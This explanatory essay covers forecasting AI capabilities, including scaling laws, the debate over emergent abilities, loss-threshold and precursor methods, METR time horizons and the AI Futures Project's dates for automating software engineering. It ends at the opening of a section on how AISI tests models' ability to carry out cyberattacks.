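Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss is proportional to computing^(−0.05), where computing is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Ten times the computing lowers the loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Some of their trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Since nobody can predict text perfectly, the curve must eventually flatten, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form with a floor:

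loss = floor + A × computing^(−α)

It is not obvious why the loss falls so smoothly. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small models learned to predict random walks on a random network. The loss followed a power law even though neither the walks nor the network contained one, so the cause need not lie in the statistics of language. Averaging the loss over all tokens also helps to keep the fall smooth. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model suddenly learns to add, and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, its overall loss falls by only 0.00005.

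### Flat scores that suddenly rise

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones had. On tasks that tested these abilities, scores stayed near random guessing as models grew, then rose well above it. The table gives the smallest model in each family that showed each ability.

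| Ability | Model | Parameters | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

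A lack of improvement in smaller models can mislead forecasters. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times as much computing.

Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds were not fixed. Better training data, for example, could lower them. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, using less computing. A threshold stated as a number of parameters therefore goes out of date as training methods improve. The tests soon became easy too. Math word problems were beyond the models of 2020, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on GSM8K, a standard set of them.

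### Ten steps in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers could create sudden jumps in ability by how they scored answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole task right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average mistakes in ten steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
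|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

As language models improve, they make steadily fewer mistakes, but if a researcher gives credit only for perfect answers, the models' scores stay near zero and then rise steeply. A small test makes the rise look even steeper because it can miss rare successes. For example, if an answer requires ten steps and a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, a test of 100 questions has a 91% chance of recording no successes.

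Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above zero. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. Finally, they made new "emergent abilities" appear in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

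The survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, finds the evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues against emergence less conclusive than it looks. Counting wrong digits is an odd way to judge arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The graphs that show small models scoring above zero use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. The test for emergence was also strict. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the range of a model family's scores by the median step between one size and the next and, according to the survey, required a result above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

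The argument about scoring is sound for tasks like long addition, but the capability threshold is still real and important for the user. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but neither is useful. The same is true of a long computer program or a complete cyberattack, where one failed step can ruin the whole task. To have an even chance of finishing ten steps, a model must get each one right 93.3% of the time, and for a hundred steps, 99.3%.

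Despite the word "mirage", the two sides partly agree. Wei accepts that a smoother score would be very valuable if it let people predict the jump, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the Stanford paper did not explain how to predict which scores would jump, or when.

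To use p¹⁰, a forecaster also needs to know the steps. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), Boaz Barak doubts that people can always break a task into steps before anyone has solved it. The parts also may not form a sequence. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes abilities that combine several skills. Each skill improves smoothly, and the skills' success rates multiply in the same way.

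The steps may not be independent either, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model gets every step right on 90% of problems and every step wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 0.9, but it solves 90% of the problems rather than the 35% expected if the steps were independent.

### Jumps that survive a finer score

Some jumps remain even when researchers give partial credit. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside small models. They studied Pythia, a public set of language models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random starting values.

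One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the text. The probability a model gave to the right token, a fine-grained score, stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens influence a prediction. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the ability. The jump therefore reflected a change in the model, not just the way it was scored.

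The timing depended partly on chance. Models of the same size learned the task at different points, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models learned sooner on average.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, trained 200 to 250 small models at each size. Near the threshold, the results formed two clusters, one of failures and one of successes. The share of successes rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trains only one model at each size sees a sudden change from failure to success. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the one after. A forecaster could give the probability of success at each size, even though nobody can predict which model will succeed first.

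Sun and Wang (2025) ran a much larger test and found no sharp transitions. They used public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores changed continuously with size on all twelve, often in waves, and on some tests they fell among the largest models. This is good evidence that size alone does not produce a jump at the same point in all models. It is weaker evidence about any one model family, because if families jump at different sizes due to differences in their training data, the average over thousands of models will still be smooth.

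### Predicting the point of emergence

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for thresholds in loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were a set of exam questions and a set of math word problems in each language, and scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exam tests, the jump remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

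A forecaster can estimate when a model will reach a loss threshold. With Kaplan's exponent, lowering the loss from 2.4 to a threshold of 2.2 takes (2.4 ÷ 2.2)²⁰, or about 5.7 times as much computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments, puts the growth in training computing at five times a year. At that pace, the model will reach the threshold in about 13 months. If the threshold is really 2.1, it will take about 20 months, because loss falls so slowly that a small error in the threshold causes a large error in the computing needed.

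The main weakness of this method is that researchers find the threshold only after some model has crossed it, so it helps them predict when another model will acquire the ability, but not when the first one will. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports similar thresholds in small models, except that the smallest model acquired one ability at a somewhat higher loss than the other models did.

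Models with similar loss can also differ in ability when their training data differ. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who gave two copies of Llama 2 further training in a new language. One copy was trained only on text in that language, while 20% of the other's text was in English. The two ended up almost equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their test scores differed by up to seven percentage points. In Basque, the score of the copy trained with some English jumped by eight points early in training, while the other copy's score never rose sharply.

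Finer-grained scores can reveal progress before a model reaches any threshold. Hu and colleagues (2023) had a model attempt each problem repeatedly until it succeeded, to measure success rates far too low to show up on an ordinary test. They could then extrapolate the trend to larger models, though they tried this only up to 2.4 billion parameters.

Wu and Lo (2024) found another kind of hidden progress by sorting questions by difficulty. As models grew, they first got worse at the hard questions and better at the easy ones, and then both trends reversed. The overall score stayed flat while these trends cancelled out, then rose once models were improving on both groups. Forecasting each group separately predicted the rise better than fitting one curve to the overall score.

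Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to make a weak model show the ability early. Fine-tuning means giving a model further training on examples of one task. A model that scores at chance when it sees only a few examples in its prompt may do better after fine-tuning, and the more examples it trains on, the weaker the model can be. Snell and colleagues describe the score with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

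score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. It depends on D, the number of training examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit this curve to fine-tuned models, then extend it down to the handful of examples in a normal prompt. Suppose k is 0.1, α is 1, C is 1.8 and the logarithm is natural. The bend comes at a loss of 2.65 with 5,000 examples, 2.42 with 500 and 2.19 with 50. A model with a loss of 2.3 therefore rises above chance if it is fine-tuned on 500 examples, but not on 50. With five examples, the bend is at 1.96, so a model that has not been fine-tuned should acquire the ability at that loss.

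Snell and colleagues fitted the law to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked its predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. In all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their threshold for success. They then removed the strongest copies to see how early they could have made a successful prediction. The last column converts their results to time, assuming computing grows fivefold each year.

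| Test | Computing at emergence, relative to the strongest model needed for the forecast | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

An error of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to about seven months by the earlier calculation, so a prediction could count as successful even if its date was off by most of the warning time. Many of the predictions were much closer. The method was not fully reliable even within its range. One forecast for GSM8K failed, although an earlier one made with weaker models had succeeded.

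The researchers also tried a harder case, a programming test called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because no LLaMA 2 model of that size existed.

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the computing, but these were on tasks where small models already scored above chance. When models still scored no better than chance, Snell and colleagues could predict the results only of models trained with up to about four times as much computing.

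### Forecasts within a single training run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the training step at which one particular model would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has appeared before. If "blue" was followed by "kettle" earlier in the text, a model with this ability predicts "kettle" when "blue" appears again. Researchers already knew that an attention head focused on the previous token forms first, so Howe used its development as a precursor.

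Howe trained 30 two-layer models, identical except for their random starting values. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The previous-token head passed a set level a median of 975 steps earlier, giving notice of about 15% of training. A rule based on falling loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the jump was already under way.

The runs did not differ much, so a forecaster who guessed 6,500 steps every time would never have been wrong by more than 900. Howe's forecasts were still clearly better. Their intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the right answer in all 15 runs set aside for testing. With the rule fixed in advance, the intervals contained the right answer in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

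To count false alarms, Howe trained models that were blocked from acquiring the ability, for example by removing all repetition from their training text. The simple rule gave no false alarms in the original language. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. A stricter rule, which also required some early improvement at the task itself, gave none. With the appropriate rule for each language, there were no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

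Several of Howe's other predictions failed:

- The gap of 975 steps was not constant. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, made it 2.3 times as long. Howe replaced it with a ratio, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor does. If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. This rule passed a new test in five runs out of five.
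- In earlier experiments on small networks that learned arithmetic or recognised images, warning levels fitted to one kind of task did not work on the other.
- One signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it was mostly detecting changes that the experimenter had made to the training. It failed when Howe tested it on new runs.

Howe also examined public models with up to about a billion parameters. The precursor came before the ability in all three families, but this tested the order of events, not the timing of individual runs. All five sets of Pythia models Howe examined acquired induction at the same point in training, after about 2.1 billion tokens.

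### Why frontier models are harder to forecast

Howe could use a precursor because researchers had already worked out how induction develops. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for most of the abilities that worry governments, such as planning or deception.

Howe could also train more than a hundred language models on one consumer graphics card. By early 2026, a single training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, cost around $500 million in computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers cannot repeat such a run 30 times to calibrate a forecast, or train blocked versions to count false alarms. They could do both with smaller models, but would then have to assume that the results carry over to frontier models. Developers also change their data and methods from one model to the next, and Howe's results show that a change in method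 can make a fixed rule unreliable.

Models can gain new abilities after their main training run. For example, they became sharply better at adding large numbers when users asked them to work step by step. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed this improvement, because the models' parameters had not changed.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that people could partly predict average performance across many tasks, but left open how far ahead they could predict a specific ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that researchers still disagreed about how unpredictable leaps in ability were, and that it was not yet clear whether new methods would make them easier to forecast. The studies by Howe and by Baherwani and colleagues came out later that year, but neither examined a model much larger than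 a billion parameters, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019.

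## Dating the automation of software engineering

METR measures language models by their time horizon, which is closer to a programmer's job than training loss is. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Forecasters extrapolate the growth in time horizons to estimate when AI will take over software engineering.

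### How METR measures a time horizon

For the results it published in March 2025, METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. It timed skilled people on them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a falling logistic curve to each model's results:

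chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

The chance of success is 50% when the task is as long as the horizon. The number b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The table uses a horizon of 16 hours and a b of 1.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

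This model's 80% horizon is four hours. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 16 hours; it may finish in minutes.

The best models' horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR then released version 1.1 of the test, which has 228 tasks and increases the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks did not change the long-run trend, but they made recent growth look faster.

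| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using the original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of period matters even more than the choice of tasks. A threshold nine doublings away would be 4.8, 3.2 or 2.2 years in the future at the three rates in the last column.

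### Models that outgrow the test

The estimates also get less certain as the models improve. The last row comes from Understanding AI, a newsletter, and the others from METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
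| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Its lower bound is slightly below the estimate for the model Anthropic had released three months earlier.

METR can locate the 50% point accurately only if a model fails many of the tasks at some length. When a model passes nearly everything, the fitted curve depends on a few of the longest tasks. The lengths of these tasks are uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest and estimated the rest.

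Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached a time horizon of about 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes this as the upper edge of what METR could measure and repeats METR's warning that results there are noisy. In November METR published a new version of the measurement, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

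These later results allow a rough test of the trend. Suppose a forecaster had started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in late November 2025 and projected 300 days ahead, to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The 196-day doubling time gives 15 hours, the 131-day one gives 26, and the 89-day one gives 55. If a working week is 40 hours, the actual result fell between the two higher forecasts, and the 196-day trend was much too slow. The test is only rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

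### From a time horizon to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses the horizon to date a milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, starts with METR's trend and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, first assumed an 80% horizon of three years of human work.

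The model links the horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar because the doubling time could change. If it were steady, the crossing-date formula would now give a date. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company that doubles its computing and finds a training method that needs half as much computing for the same result quadruples its effective compute.

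If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles three times a year, nine doublings require a thousandfold increase in compute, which takes three years. If a shortage of chips or money cuts compute growth to fivefold a year, the same increase takes 4.3 years.

AI can also speed growth up. As AI takes over more of the coding, researchers can set up experiments faster and improve the software sooner, although they still have to wait for chips to run the experiments on. The forecasting model calculates this speed-up at each date and feeds it back into the growth of effective compute. An early version counted part of the speed-up twice, because it treated the current rate of progress as what people would achieve alone, although AI was already helping, and then added AI's help on top. The group corrected this in August 2026.

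Finally, the forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to produce a probability distribution, which they then adjust by judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another member of the group, moved his median for an Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085.

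### The required horizon and the difficulty of each doubling

The group's model also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. The forecasters argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, and that a horizon doubling at a steady rate would never become infinite. This is a reasonable argument about the eventual horizon, but it doesn't show that the doublings are already getting easier, or how quickly they will.

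The next table shows how much depends on this. Its figures are based on an 80% horizon of four hours in April 2026, a working year of 2,000 hours, and an assumed four months for the first doubling. They leave out changes in computing and any extra speed-up from AI.

| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling 10% slower than the last |
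|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | April 2028 | April 2029 | October 2030 |
| 3 years | July 2028 | October 2029 | January 2032 |
| 100 years | December 2028 | June 2031 | September 2037 |

Raising the requirement a hundredfold delays the forecast date by only eight months if the doublings get quicker, but by seven years if they get slower. A forecaster who doesn't expect the doublings to get quicker therefore has to defend a specific requirement, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

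The AI Futures Project now says the method has huge weaknesses, because it is unclear which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and because people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up.

### How the dates moved

In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. AI 2027 was somewhat faster than its authors' median forecasts. The model behind it gave 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland's own median was 2030. A superhuman coder is a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, which the medians below refer to.

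| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model, with less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in horizons, and for Kokotajlo a lower required horizon |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more ways of setting the threshold |

The December revision moved the model's date three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new data. The April revision reversed much of that delay. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that both forecasters had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which they shortened to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland) after METR's version 1.1 and strong results from new models.

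Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that brings the date forward by about six months. The change may be sensible, but it lowered the threshold while the models were already getting closer to it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the crossing-date formula applies to that quantity.

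Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. His final date is earlier because growth speeds up in the full model.

The group prefers this method because it thinks the required uplift is easier to guess than the required horizon. But the current uplift is harder to measure. The formula gives May 2029 if the current uplift was 1.2, near the top of what METR found in one study, and September 2027 if it was 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The growth rate is also doubtful because it relies partly on a rise from 1.25 to 4 in Anthropic's surveys. The first figure was a median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool, while the second was an average from a later survey.

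The third method is to extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue and guess how much it would earn when it reached the milestone. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's website trusted this method least, because sales can rise with adoption and financing while the models stay the same.

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods and took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason, because he guessed the main inputs to all three himself and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The group concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

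The August forecasts differ more in their late dates than in their early ones.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In RAND's 1964 study, the experts' 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% date. In these forecasts, it is about 3 times as far away for Kokotajlo, 10 times for Halstead and 13 times for Lifland. Halstead and Lifland see a good chance of an early arrival but also a real chance that something unforeseen delays it for decades, which the median alone does not show. All the dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival would not prove the forecasts wrong if a government had slowed development.

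The group has also compared actual progress with its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August the group estimated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

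In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, at which AI can replace a company's human researchers as well as its programmers. The median date for this milestone in the remaining futures was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now expect it in 2027, which implies an Automated Coder by then too.

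The filtered result deserves caution because it comes from the few simulations in which the inputs happened to be extreme. When something seems to happen that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong, and the group says it has not worked out why. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

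### Is 50% success enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Few companies would keep a programmer who failed at half of their tasks. He also says that nobody has data on the tasks models complete 95% or 99% of the time.

The fitted curve gives some idea of how much stricter success standards shorten the horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four, as in the first table. On the fitted curve, its 95% horizon is about 50 minutes and its 99% horizon about ten minutes. If the curve keeps its shape and the horizon doubles every four months, a stricter standard delays the date of automation by a fixed amount. A task that a model now completes half the time would reach an 80% success rate after eight months and 99% after about 27 months.

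There is evidence for this up to a success rate of 80%. Nathan Witkin, one of the benchmark's harshest critics, accepts in *Against the METR graph* that 80% horizons have improved at a similar rate to 50% ones. At 99% the curve is a guess, as Marcus says. A few badly written tasks or wrong answer keys would stop any model from scoring that high. The AI Futures Project's requirement is already an 80% horizon, so the objection applies more to popular readings of METR's graph than to the group's forecast.

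### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and he quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A computer can score every task, which rules out most questions of judgement. The model never has to work with or compete against anyone else. It rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. Witkin also thinks that METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from among its own contacts.

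METR's November 2026 results support him on judgement. The new version includes a task in which models design tests of AI and METR's researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If engineers need this kind of judgement for even a small part of their work, it could be the last ability that models acquire, and so determine the date of full automation.

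OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks unaided in March and October 2026. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve to those estimates, assuming that tasks in the first group are 2.8 hours long and those in the second are 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
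| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is rough, especially at 80%, which lies well outside the data. Ramez Naam used OpenAI's monthly data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and got a similar answer. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

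Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer. Naam notes that an expert who already knows the field might be up to ten times as fast, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Redwood Research similarly estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and sees no sign that this gap is growing quickly.

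A constant gap matters little to the AI Futures Project's forecast, because the group sets its required horizon on METR's scale and can adjust it for the gap. A widening gap would delay the forecast date. In the fitted figures, whether the gap widens depends on the success rate used. The 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. We would expect this if agents got better at long tasks but kept failing some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as misunderstanding the request. The forecast uses an 80% horizon to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, so Naam's finding is a serious problem for it if the pattern lasts.

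Seven months of data cannot show whether it will. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. Such changes could also hide some improvement, if researchers give harder tasks to agents they have come to trust. Success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

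### One threshold or many

A reader of the August update questioned whether any amount of uplift implies that a company could do without programmers. If AI did its share of the work instantly, the speed-up would be

uplift = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people

An uplift of 20 then leaves 5% of the work to people, and an uplift of 32, the median in the group's full model, leaves about 3%. A company could be 20 times as fast and still need all of its engineers' skills for that last 5%. The group replied on its website that AI will take over more and more of the work until it can do everything, so uplift is a fair measure of how close it is to that point. The full model assumes this by having the automated share of coding follow a growth curve with a ceiling above 100%, so no task stays out of reach forever. The group thinks it is unrealistic that people would always be better at some important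 coding task. That seems right, but the curve's shape still determines how long the last few percent will take to automate.

General AI is harder to date than an Automated Coder because AI's abilities are so uneven. A single time horizon for all work would average over tasks that AI will master years apart. METR (2026) found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, the visual tasks lag by 21 to 27 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On another benchmark, made up of freelance programming jobs with known prices, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

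### Forecasts that were too cautious

The critics expect real progress to lag behind the trend, but several careful forecasters predicted too little progress in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, whose influential 2020 report put the median date for general AI at 2050, forecast in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon on METR's test would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half that the following month, and by March Cotra considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra then exceeded her figure with a horizon of a working week, months before the end of the year.

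Redwood Research made a similar error about programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check. It had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but now estimates that they are about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. So the same models can be far ahead of METR's trend on these tasks and well behind it on the everyday work of an AI company.

Cotra's forecast was close to a plain extrapolation of METR's original trend. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 with a doubling time of 196 days gives a time horizon of 22 hours at the end of 2026. The same calculation gives 45 hours with the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for models since 2023.

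## AI systems that carry out complete cyberattacks

A model that can write and debug software can also find and exploit mistakes in other people's software. Anyone who can run such a model without restrictions can use it for cyberattacks with no further engineering, whereas turning the discovery of fission into a weapon took years of engineering.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests AI models before release, has measured their ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. It uses narrow tasks, which each test a single skill, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete an attack from start to finish without help. The narrow tasks have four difficulty levels, ranging from tasks for people with little security knowledge to tasks for experts with over ten years' experience.

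### Why the whole operation matters

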